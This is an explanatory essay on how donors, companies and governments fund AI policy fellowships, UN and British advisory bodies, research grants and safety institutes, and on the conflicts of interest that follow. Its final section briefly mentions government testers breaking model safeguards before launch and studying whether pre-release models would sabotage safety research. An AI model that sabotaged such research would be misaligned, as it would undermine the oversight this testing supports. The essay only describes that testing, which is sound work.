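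Horizon's original backer was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Washington Examiner reported that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023. That is more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent non-profit. Horizon has other donors, such as the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, but it would have been much smaller without the couple's money.

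Horizon selects the fellows and gives them about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy is made. They then talk to possible hosts, and both sides must agree to a placement. The host and the fellow decide what the fellow works on. In 2023 most fellows received $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000, plus money for health insurance. Both amounts are below the $132,552 at which the Senate required fellows to disclose their finances in 2021. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards.

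Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, counted more than 50 fellows placed and found that every fellow who had finished the programme was still working in policy or public service. Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to its members and relied partly on interviews with fellows, so its account was likely to be favourable. The retention figure also matters to critics, because a fellowship that leads to a permanent job can affect an office long after the donor stops paying. According to the Washington Examiner, nine fellows had gone to Republican congressional offices and six to Democratic ones.

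### What Horizon's critics have shown

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, some of whom were involved in talks on AI legislation. It described the fellows as part of a network that steered Washington towards speculative long-term dangers and away from present harms such as biased algorithms. Critics of the network also said that its favoured policies, such as licences for developers of the most advanced models, could protect leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz and Schmidt were early investors in Anthropic.

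Criticism from the right came later. The Washington Examiner stressed Horizon's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. The Examiner's main concern was export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support and the chip designer Nvidia has fought. In Politico's account, the network may benefit large AI companies, but the later critics describe fellows who work on rules that reduce a large AI company's sales.

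Politico's main claims were about where the fellows worked and which risks their funder cared about. The Washington Examiner made more specific claims, which are easier to check.

- **A fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee.** Horizon's own profile of her described work "supporting export controls". But the committee is responsible for export-control law, so a staff member there might well do such work whoever paid her.
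- **A fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security.** He studied whether export controls could reduce risks from AI combined with biology. This is the agency that administers the controls.
- **The GAIN AI Act.** Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced this bill in 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. His office did not reply when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with it.

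The GAIN AI Act is the only named bill among them. Banks had his own reasons to introduce it, since he was already a hawk on China and his office had written letters about Nvidia with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, but the fellow may still have drafted all of it. Congress left the provision out of the final defence act for 2026, which limits what the fellow can have achieved through it.

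An older case offers stronger evidence than any published about Horizon. In 2016 the American Nuclear Society, whose members work in the nuclear industry, was paying Benjamin Reinke $60,000 a year as a fellow at the Senate energy committee. POGO found a blog post in which he described working on a large energy bill, and a speech in which the committee's chair thanked him by name for that work. The society had lobbied for the bill's nuclear provisions, and several of them resembled its published positions. Even so, POGO could not tell which sections he had worked on, and it did not accuse the society of using him to manipulate the law. Nobody has produced a similar record linking a Horizon fellow to the text of a bill.

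Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves the agenda to hosts. Its fundraising policy rules out money from donors who want the fellowship to produce specific policy outcomes. Zwetsloot described the relationship with Open Philanthropy as "hands-off" from the start and said that people who have worked at AI companies are sometimes among those companies' sharpest critics. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against strict AI regulation.

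These answers respond well to the charge that a donor dictates the fellows' work, but they are less convincing about the donor's influence on which subjects get covered. Open Philanthropy worried about AI and biotechnology, and most of the fellows specialise in one or the other. Tim Stretton of POGO called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws in a field where their funder has an interest. By that standard, though, foundations could not pay for expertise in any subject they care about, which would rule out most of the expertise they would be willing to fund.

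### Other donors and a company that sells AI

TechCongress, which has placed technologists with members and committees of Congress since 2016, also depends on foundations but attracts less suspicion than Horizon. Its fellows cover a wider range of subjects, including privacy and cybersecurity, and it is less closely associated with any single donor's worldview. As at Horizon, fellows and offices choose each other. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher who had worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, joined the office of Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing opponent of mass surveillance, through the programme and stayed on as an adviser. Soghoian's later work on privacy more likely reflects goals he and Wyden shared before they met than the influence of the programme's donors.

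Some fellowship money comes from companies with a direct commercial interest. In December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund a group of AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in Congress. In the British fellowships that Meta funded, the Alan Turing Institute is the intermediary between Meta and the government, much as FAS was for Schmidt Futures. Unlike Schmidt Futures, Meta develops AI models and competes with companies that want government business.

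The British fellows' work is technical. The government suggested projects such as translation for national security and using planning data to speed up building approvals. The fellows are therefore unlikely to write rules for Meta. If they favour their funder, they will probably do so through which models they choose and how hard they make it to switch to others.

This kind of influence is unusually easy to check because the government promised to release most of the tools as open source. Once it does, anyone can read the code to see which models the tools use, and engineers can test whether competitors' models work instead. If most of the tools ran only on Meta's models when others were cheaper or better, that would be good evidence of a bias toward Meta. If the tools work with any model, Meta will have paid mainly for goodwill.

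### Instruction, selection or extra staff

Suppose a fellow drafts an AI bill that their funder likes. The funder may have asked for it, the programme may have chosen a fellow who already shared the funder's views, or the office may have already wanted such a bill but had no one who could write it. More than one of these explanations can be true, but each leaves different evidence.

Evidence that a donor instructed a fellow would be messages between them about policy, or drafts that changed after a meeting. The published emails in the Schmidt case are about who would pay, and Horizon's critics have produced no messages between donors and fellows about policy. A programme can adopt rules that make instruction easier to rule out. When POGO ran its own congressional fellowship in 2018 and 2019, it discussed only pay, personnel matters and administration with fellows, and published each stipend,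 according to Stretton. Fellows also agreed not to work on anything that would benefit POGO.

Selection is harder to detect because it can happen without contact or bad faith. A programme that never asks about ideology can still attract applicants who think like its donor, since they know who funds it and care about the same problems. The staff who choose among them may come from the same circles. Open Philanthropy was also the main funder of Zwetsloot's former employer, the Georgetown think tank. A researcher could test for selection by surveying applicants anonymously before anyone is chosen, then comparing the successful applicants with those rejected and with technical staff whom Congress hired by other routes. If the fellows supported AI licences much more than the other staff did, but no more than the rejected applicants did, the difference would come from who applies rather than whom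 Horizon picks.

The first evidence for the third explanation is that Congress has little AI expertise. Irwin (2026) found in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...* that, as of October 2026, apparently no member of the House directly employed anyone who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who was about to recruit the first such employee, said that in every other office AI was one of several subjects a staffer handled. In an office like that, a full-time specialist whom the office doesn't have to pay will get a lot done, even if the member sets every task.

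Extra staff should raise an office's output without changing its direction. In a hypothetical case, 20 offices that each introduce one AI bill a year ask for a fellow, and ten get one. The hosts then introduce three bills a year while the others still introduce one, so the fellows account for about 20 additional bills a year. If the hawks' new bills restrict chip exports and the privacy advocates' new bills protect personal data, the members are still deciding the direction. If members with very different records all begin to propose what the donor favours, selection or instruction is the better explanation, and researchers would need the messages and drafts to tell which.

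The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because fellows choose among offices and may prefer those that were about to take up AI anyway. It would also miss any effect the offer of a fellow has before one arrives. By Hall and Deardorff's reasoning, offering free AI specialists influences what Congress spends its time on, even if members direct all of the work. To measure that, a researcher would also need to track the hosts' work on other subjects. Bills and their sponsors are public, and Horizon presumably knows which offices asked for a fellow and didn't get one, so most of this research could be done without access to private email.

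## Secretariats and research programmes paid for by donors

Donors sometimes pay for secretariats, which handle an advisory body's work from the first meeting to the published report, as well as for fellows, who each help one office with part of its work. Three governments and a private foundation support the UN's AI panel, and AI companies help fund a research programme led by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Public funding doesn't remove every conflict of interest, however. Eric Schmidt invested in AI companies while he chaired an American commission that Congress paid for.

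### What a secretariat controls

Suppose 40 unpaid experts and three full-time drafters have three months to write a report on AI. Each expert can spare ten working days, while each drafter has about 65. The drafters will soon know the text better than almost any of the experts.

A secretariat sets the calendar, so it can give one chapter a full day's discussion and circulate another the evening before a deadline. It also searches the literature. If it finds 600 relevant papers and cites 150, members can check those 150 but will miss the rest unless they already know them. The secretariat also writes the first draft, which matters because busy people tend to correct sentences rather than propose a different chapter. When one reviewer then wants to call a risk "likely" and another prefers "possible", the secretariat merges their comments and picks a word that may remain in the published report.

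If a company employs one member of a 40-person body, that member may favour the company, but the other 39 can correct a slanted paragraph. The secretariat's staff handle every chapter, so who pays for the secretariat may matter more than who employs a member.

A donor influences the advice indirectly, because the donor funds an office, the office hires drafters, and the members revise the drafts. Few donors know enough about a draft to ask for changes. Pressure is more likely to come from the need to renew the grant, since a drafter whose job ends with it has a reason to leave out a finding that would annoy the donor. Permanent staff have less reason to do so, and a chair with time to read everything can put the finding back.

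### Who pays for and staffs the UN panel

The UN created its AI panel in August 2025 without giving it new money. In the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources and mandates". It also encouraged states, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily, on condition that their contributions be made public. An earlier UN draft (2025) invited the same donors without that condition, and a later draft (2025) added it. Members receive no fee, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*.

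In the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's secretariat thanks four donors for money and in-kind support: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation built on the fortune of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The secretariat says the panel could not have done its work without them.

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat. Nine of the 21 people on the staff list come from that office, including its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, and two people responsible for fundraising and logistics. Another nine, listed as rapporteurs, come from five other UN bodies, including the culture and education agency UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. The other three, from the United Nations University, helped with editing and drafting.

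Those three drafters report to the panel on the content and language of its texts, so the panel can tell a drafter to restore a paragraph without asking the office that raises the money. They report to their university on administrative matters, and must also meet the secretariat's deadlines and share what they write with it. The UN's *FAQ* describes the secretariat's role as "enabling" and states that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

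Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, reports in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that member states were unwilling to make the technology office the secretariat and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. He writes that UN bodies compete for a shrinking supply of donations, and that some lobby governments to expand their own mandates at other agencies' expense.

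UN staff may therefore have interests in the panel's conclusions. The preliminary report calls for "sustained investment" in countries' capacity to shape, evaluate and deploy AI. Several of the agencies that supplied rapporteurs help countries build that capacity, so the recommendation could help them raise money. But the report also presents evidence that most countries can't assess the most advanced models, and 40 experts from around the world might well have reached the same conclusion without any UN staff involved.

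### Objections to the panel's independence

A week after the report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argued that naming the donors was not enough. The report doesn't give the amounts, the split between money and in-kind support, or any conditions. Readers can't tell whether Germany, for example, paid for a meeting room or for half the staff. Tucker and colleagues also found it awkward that a body worried about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and firms should depend on three high-income governments and a fund that grew out of technology wealth. They added that none of this was evidence of capture.

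They also asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The UN's account of its AI panel largely answers this objection because it rules out UN approval of the findings. The report also describes the panel as having full discretion over its content. Oweke points out a drawback of this freedom. The AI panel's few elected leaders have to write their own rules on conflicts of interest and drafting, whereas at the IPCC a plenary of all member states sets them.

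Tucker and colleagues also object to the report's priorities. They think it emphasizes the most advanced models and catastrophic risk, and covers the everyday harms and inequalities of existing systems much more thinly. They connect this to the research interests of some prominent members, whose integrity they do not doubt. The report's contents page gives their objection only limited support. Of the eight headline findings, three are about advanced capabilities, the few companies that train frontier models, and AI agents. Three others are about unequal access and the conditions countries need to benefit from AI, and the remaining two are about shared reality and human rights. Counting headings doesn't measure how deeply the report covers each subject, but the count doesn't suggest that it ignored inequality.

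The text also does not look friendly to the industry. It warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms could undermine democratic accountability. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticises the report but singles out one of its findings as sensible, namely that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. That finding places responsibility on the companies that make those decisions.

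The same critics object that the report relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, even though it warns about companies assessing their own models. Donors are unlikely to explain this reliance. The *International AI Safety Report* also had to draw on companies' own evidence, and the UN panel faced the same problem with less time. Its members had three months, in which they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

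Tucker and colleagues disclose ties of their own. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press has received grants from the Omidyar Network, but it still published their article attacking the way the panel handles Omidyar's money.

### The members' declarations and the Byline Times investigation

The General Assembly required candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and to keep doing so after appointment. The UN chose 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. It assessed the declarations of interest before nominating anyone and, where necessary, agreed on measures such as recusal, according to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), an essay on how public bodies check the roles of a single expert.

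Neither the resolution nor the UN's selection process excluded company employees. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The EU would not have allowed these members on its scientific panel. Before the UN settled the rules, the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, asked it to exclude industry-backed members and to stop donors from shaping the agenda, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*.

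A member's ties to a state can also cause concern. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. According to the UN's record of the debate, Ukraine's representative alleged that this person had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine is at war with Russia and so was not neutral, but the concern would apply to any member whose career depends on one government.

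In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel's members had close ties to private donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

A tie to a company's funder is less direct than a job at the company, and the direction of any bias is hard to predict from the tie alone. Suppose a professor's laboratory has a grant from a foundation whose founder owns shares in Anthropic. The professor may never have dealt with Anthropic, but may hope for another grant from someone who would lose money if governments restricted the company. However, the founder may have funded the laboratory because he worries about what companies like Anthropic are building.

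The UN has therefore acknowledged that there were interests, but not that they altered the report. This is consistent with the earlier assessment of declarations, since agreeing on recusals requires a way to recognise conflicts. Readers would need to know which members withdrew from which discussions to judge how well the process worked. Tucker and colleagues asked for public declarations and a standing committee to enforce recusal.

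### Why Mila got a British contract without competition

Britain pays for much of the support behind the *International AI Safety Report*. AISI shares the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal institute that the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, founded. In April 2025 the government announced that it would give Mila a £720,000 contract without a competition. According to Kahl, the first reason it gave was "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair ...".

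The report needed researchers and writers who answered to the chair, and Mila could employ them. If each cost £80,000 a year, including tax and overheads, the contract would pay for nine people for a year. An open competition might have produced a cheaper bid from a consultancy or another university, but the winning bidder's staff would then have worked for a chair at a different institution, perhaps in a different country.

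The arrangement may have made the report more independent of the British government. If AISI had employed all the support staff, civil servants would have controlled their appraisals and promotions. People on Mila's payroll had some distance from the ministry, although the ministry still provided the money. But Britain's choice of chair more or less determined who would get the contract. An institution with a famous founder can get a lot of public work this way without anyone comparing it with the alternatives.

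British procurement law required the government to assess conflicts of interest before awarding the contract, and it did. Someone asked in the House of Lords whether the government would publish the assessment or at least a summary. According to Kahl, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that an assessment had taken place, which the government had given. Kahl rightly warns against treating a confidential assessment as a missing one. But outsiders can't tell whether officials considered only Bengio's link to Mila or his other roles as well.

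### The Alignment Project and its backers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also leads the Alignment Project, a fund for research into how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. AISI now puts the total at more than £27 million and lists 16 backers. They include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and philanthropic organisations such as Schmidt Sciences.

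The fund offers researchers grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power worth up to £5 million, according to the launch announcement excerpted in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). Amazon and Anthropic provide computing power. A team that relies on donated computing may have to design its experiment around what the donor offers, rather than renting whatever machines suit the experiment, as it could with a cash grant.

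Companies can benefit from the fund without choosing which projects win. Better alignment methods would make their products safer and easier to sell, whichever university invented them. The public would gain too, so this shared interest isn't improper, but it does affect which subjects get money. If companies will add to a fund for alignment but not to one for studying job losses, each pound a government puts into the first supports more research than a pound put into the second. The companies' contribution works like the matching grant Hall and Deardorff describe, except that it goes to a government programme instead of a legislator.

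The project's 16 backers may also be less independent of one another than one would expect from their number. They include Anthropic, a private company, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that pays for ambitious research. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, took a senior global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep the ARIA post. In a letter to the AI minister, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether some conflicts are too significant to manage through recusal (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

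### The grant to LawZero

The Alignment Project's advisory board includes Bengio and Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board. The fund supports 60 projects, one of which Bengio leads at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. That project aims to develop a "safe-by-design" system called Scientist AI.

In October 2026 the government told the House of Lords that LawZero's grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months, to cover staff costs and overheads. That is about 2.6% of the £27 million fund. The money goes to LawZero, and Kahl found no suggestion that it is a personal payment to Bengio. The government also said that the advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions".

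AISI's description of the process supports that answer. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Bengio would have had no vote on his own application under these rules.

But advisers can affect a competition before anyone applies. The board's task was to help guide the "direction and research focus" of the work. If an adviser persuades a fund to prioritise a method that only five teams use, including the adviser's own, reviewers could assess every proposal fairly and still be much more likely to choose the adviser's team. British guidance on grant competitions warns officials against tailoring schemes to particular applicants, although Kahl could not establish whether it covers this board.

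Two facts make such tailoring less likely here. The government published the first call for applications on the day it announced the board, so the advisers could have influenced the call only if officials had consulted them earlier. The winning projects range from mathematics and learning theory to economics and cognitive science, which is broad for a competition designed around one applicant. Neither fact rules out early influence, and the Lords answer did not cover which interests the board's members had declared or whether anyone had withdrawn.

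Familiarity is another possible influence. AISI staff ran the competition, and nine of their colleagues worked on the secretariat of the report that Bengio chaired. In Kwak's terms, Bengio had status and relationships at the institute, but as a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, he has status almost everywhere in the field. Reviewers might have rated his project highly for his reputation, for its merits, or both. AISI could test this by asking new reviewers to score a sample of proposals with the names removed, although experts would probably recognise some of the applicants.

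### One expert with several posts

Bengio also has roles at other bodies:

- He belongs to the EU's scientific panel, and earlier helped to lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice.
- He co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.
- He chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute, which is one of the Alignment Project's backers.

Kahl criticises the institutions for each checking only its own decision, and makes no allegation against Bengio. A procurement officer looks at the contract with Mila, a grant panel looks at LawZero's proposal, and the UN looks at a candidate's declaration. All three can follow their rules without anyone asking whether the roles affect one another.

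In 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope to emerging risks, partly because the UN panel would handle broader concerns. Bengio chaired the Safety Report and then became co-chair of the UN panel. Several people from Mila also contributed to the UN report, according to Mila. Tucker and colleagues accuse the UN panel of giving the broader concerns too little space. If they are right, subjects such as language inequality could receive less attention in both reports, even though neither body decided to neglect them.

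Shared leadership has advantages too. Somebody who knows both reports can prevent repetition, and a new UN panel with three months to write its first report had good reason to want an experienced co-chair. The panel's 40 members elected Bengio themselves. But a government that consults several bodies might think their judgements are independent when some of them come partly from the same person. Before counting agreement between the reports as extra evidence, it should check how many writers, staff and sources they share.

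### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018 to advise on how the United States could stay ahead of its rivals, and paid for it from the defence budget. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee appointed Schmidt, who later led it. The other members included Safra Catz of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

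Five months after his appointment, Schmidt invested in Beacon, a start-up that uses AI to manage freight. CNBC examined investment records and counted more than 50 AI investments by Schmidt or entities linked to him during his chairmanship. Some were made by venture capital firms that he and his family foundation only partly financed, so he may not have chosen all of them.

CNBC found no sign that Schmidt broke the law or any ethics rule, and his spokesperson said he had complied fully. Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, called Schmidt's AI investments "absolutely a conflict of interest" but also "technically legal". People close to Schmidt said he had reported them to the government in a confidential filing, but his biography on the commission's website did not mention them. Shaub thought he should have published the filing or stopped investing in AI until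 the commission's work ended.

The privacy group EPIC sued the commission for not releasing documents that EPIC had requested. In December 2019 a federal judge ruled that the commission was subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and in June 2020 that it also had to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act. These rulings gave the public a right to the commission's papers and to open meetings, but they did not make Schmidt's financial filing public, so the chairman's investments stayed private.

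### From the commission's drafts to federal law

Advisory bodies usually have little visible effect on legislation, but this commission's staff prepared about a hundred pages of draft law for Congress. CNBC reported that lawmakers copied some sections into federal law word for word, and that the defence act for 2023 included $75 million to carry out the commission's recommendations.

Schmidt made bigger claims at an event in September 2021. He said that the staff's work had enabled a $200 billion change to one bill, and that a similar team had comparable success with classified legislation. As the commission's chairman, he had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The copied sections are much better evidence because anyone can compare the two texts.

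They show that the advice mattered, which is usually the hardest part of a capture allegation to prove, but not that Schmidt's investments shaped it. The commission recommended $40 billion in federal spending on AI and close cooperation with American companies, which would have helped his investments along with most of the industry. But its main argument was that China was catching up, and many members of Congress who owned no AI start-ups agreed. CNBC did not report any clause that favoured the companies he had invested in over their competitors, which would have been a clearer sign of self-dealing.

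Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who runs the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, argued that a technology billionaire will always conclude that the government should give his investments more money. Schmidt's advice may be better explained by his decades in an industry where people see more technology as the answer to most problems. He could have recommended the same spending even if he had sold every share. Publishing his investments would have helped readers judge the advice, but appointing commissioners from outside the industry would have done more to broaden its perspective.

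Schmidt said that the idea of drafting legislation came from the staff and "had never occurred to me before". Congress, rather than a donor, paid the staff. The result was still friendly to industry, perhaps because the commissioners who instructed them came largely from technology companies.

### The same work on private money

The commission closed on 1 October 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit to continue the commission's work. The commission's executive director became the project's chief executive, and more than a dozen staff followed him. Robert Work, the commission's vice-chair, joined the project's board of advisers, as did Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had appointed Schmidt to the commission.

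The new project disclosed that all its money came from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. A person close to Schmidt told CNBC that the charity had no relationship to his personal investments, but the project did not publish those investments. As a private organisation, it also had no duty under freedom of information law to release records like those EPIC had won access to at the commission it succeeded.

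The switch from public to private money allows a rough comparison of the advice given under each. In its first report, published in September 2022, the project proposed a new government body to organise relations between the state and companies, similar in spirit to the commission's call for close cooperation. This continuity suggests that the change of funder made little difference, but it may only reflect that the leaders and many of the staff stayed the same.

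The speed of the move raises another possibility, that commission staff expected Schmidt to hire them next and so had a reason to please him while Congress was still paying their salaries. CNBC does not report when he made the offers. People who have spent three years on a subject and believe in their recommendations would also naturally accept a chance to continue the work.

### Earmarked gifts, pooled funds and public budgets

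Donors can earmark money for a particular task or contribute to a common fund that the recipient spends as it chooses. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to use pooled or ring-fenced money, so that nobody can link one government's support to a particular output. They also want a firewall between the panel's scientific work and the technology office, which has its own policy aims.

| Source of money | Who decides what it buys | Where pressure can come from |
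|---|---|---|
| Earmarked gift | The donor, through the terms of the gift | The choice of subject; hope of another gift |
| Pooled fund | The body or the fund's managers | The largest donor; the purpose of the fund |
| Core public budget | A government or legislature, then the body | Ministers or legislators who set next year's budget |

Suppose a panel needs $3 million a year to employ ten people. One donor offers $300,000 for a paper on AI and cyberattacks, and nobody offers anything for a paper on AI and wages. Because the money is earmarked, the panel will write about cyberattacks. The paper may be accurate and fair, but the donor has influenced what governments read about. If donors paid into a pooled fund instead, the panel could choose to write about wages.

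Pooling helps less when one donor dominates. If a single foundation supplies half the $3 million, its departure would eliminate five of the ten jobs, and the staff would know that. If ten donors give $300,000 each, losing one would eliminate a single job. Limiting each donor's share therefore matters about as much as pooling the money. Such a limit wouldn't help much if staff still treated certain posts as one donor's, as the White House science office did with the fellowship it asked Schmidt Futures to fund.

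The Alignment Project has several backers and an independent review of proposals, which makes it hard for one company to buy a particular result. But its donors have chosen to fund only alignment research, and no grant panel can correct that choice. The remedy is to fund research on neglected subjects from another budget.

A core public budget gives staff more security and spares a secretariat from fundraising, but it also gives more power to whoever approves it. Taxpayers cover AISI's core costs, for instance, so ministers could shrink the institute if they disliked its findings. An international body can reduce this risk by spreading the cost across many states, so that no single state could cause a crisis by leaving.

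The UN is well placed to do this for at least the drafters, whose independence matters most. If each of the three drafters cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $600,000, an average of about $3,100 for each of the 193 member states. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund could keep paying for travel and meetings, where a donor's preferences are less likely to influence the text.

The sum is tiny, but the politics are difficult. The agenda for the meeting that appointed the panel also included a letter about states behind on their UN payments, according to the UN's *General Assembly* transcript. Governments chose to fund the panel from existing resources and donations when they created it, and they can reconsider its terms at a review in 2027.

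## Safety institutes' budgets and their reliance on company models

Safety institutes need donors less than the UN panel does, because taxpayers cover most of their costs. But Britain's AISI and its American counterpart have to ask companies for access to unreleased models, and public money can't secure that access if a developer refuses. In September 2026, Anthropic launched a major model without letting AISI test it first. AISI has still published sharp criticism of models that companies shared with it. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, and political pressure is at least as plausible an explanation as pressure from companies.

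### Budgets and legal powers

The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to an Associated Press story (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). That would put AISI's budget at about $80 million, or roughly £60 million. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, without saying over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If spread over three years, the money would raise AISI's annual budget by about two-thirds.

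AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the 2025–26 annual report of its parent department, DSIT. Computer Weekly reported that Andy Burnham's new government would make AISI part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

The American centre belongs to the Department of Commerce. Its latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

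The EU's AI Office is harder to compare with either because it enforces a law as well as studying risks. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers and economists. That year it also offered about €9 million for outside contractors to help assess dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

| Body | Money | Staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | About $80 million a year; another £120 million promised in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff, 2025–26 | Must ask |
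| CAISSI | $10 million a year, November 2026 | A "tiny" division, according to the Associated Press | Must ask |
| EU AI Office | The Commission's budget; about €9 million for outside help with safety assessment, 2025 | More than 125 across all its work, 2025 | Can demand access to models on the EU market |

AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give AISI binding regulatory functions. The minister offered none and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

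The government has since become more open to a law on access. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah of the House of Commons science committee asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. Later that month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told another committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which allows for such a law but doesn't promise one.

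CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to pre-release reviews in the United States, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Companies have more reason to agree to a request from Washington than to one from London, because other parts of the US government have strong powers over them. In June 2026 the US government used export restrictions to cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't check what the companies have agreed to under it.

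The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents are insufficient or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. To do so, it can request access to the model through a software interface or request the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

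These powers do not include approving models before launch. They also cover only models that a developer puts on the EU market, so a company could probably avoid them by offering a model only to American customers.

### How voluntary access works

Safety institutes get early access to models through agreements with the companies. In 2024 the American centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under which it would receive major new models before and after their release. DSIT's annual report states that Britain's AISI has "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers". Britain has published broad, legally non-binding memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but not the detailed terms of access. AISI also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

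The company then decides what to lend. In 2025 Anthropic described unusually deep cooperation with government testers, which Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, summarises. It had given them:

- models at several stages of development
- versions that customers could not use
- internal security information
- early safeguards and data from classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

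In *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Whittaker writes that OpenAI reported similar voluntary work with the British and American institutes. The company's engineers usually have to spend time on such tests too, since outsiders can't set up an unreleased model without help.

Access to a model with its filters switched off matters a great deal because it lets testers learn what a criminal who got around the filters could do, rather than just what an ordinary customer can do with the public version. AISI has also used pre-release versions of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, to study whether they would sabotage safety research.

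If a company lends testers a model four weeks before launch and they break its safeguards in the first week, the company has three weeks to repair them and let the testers try again. Ticong reports that findings from this kind of work led Anthropic to change its defences. If the testers received the model on launch day instead, customers would be using the weak version during the repair.

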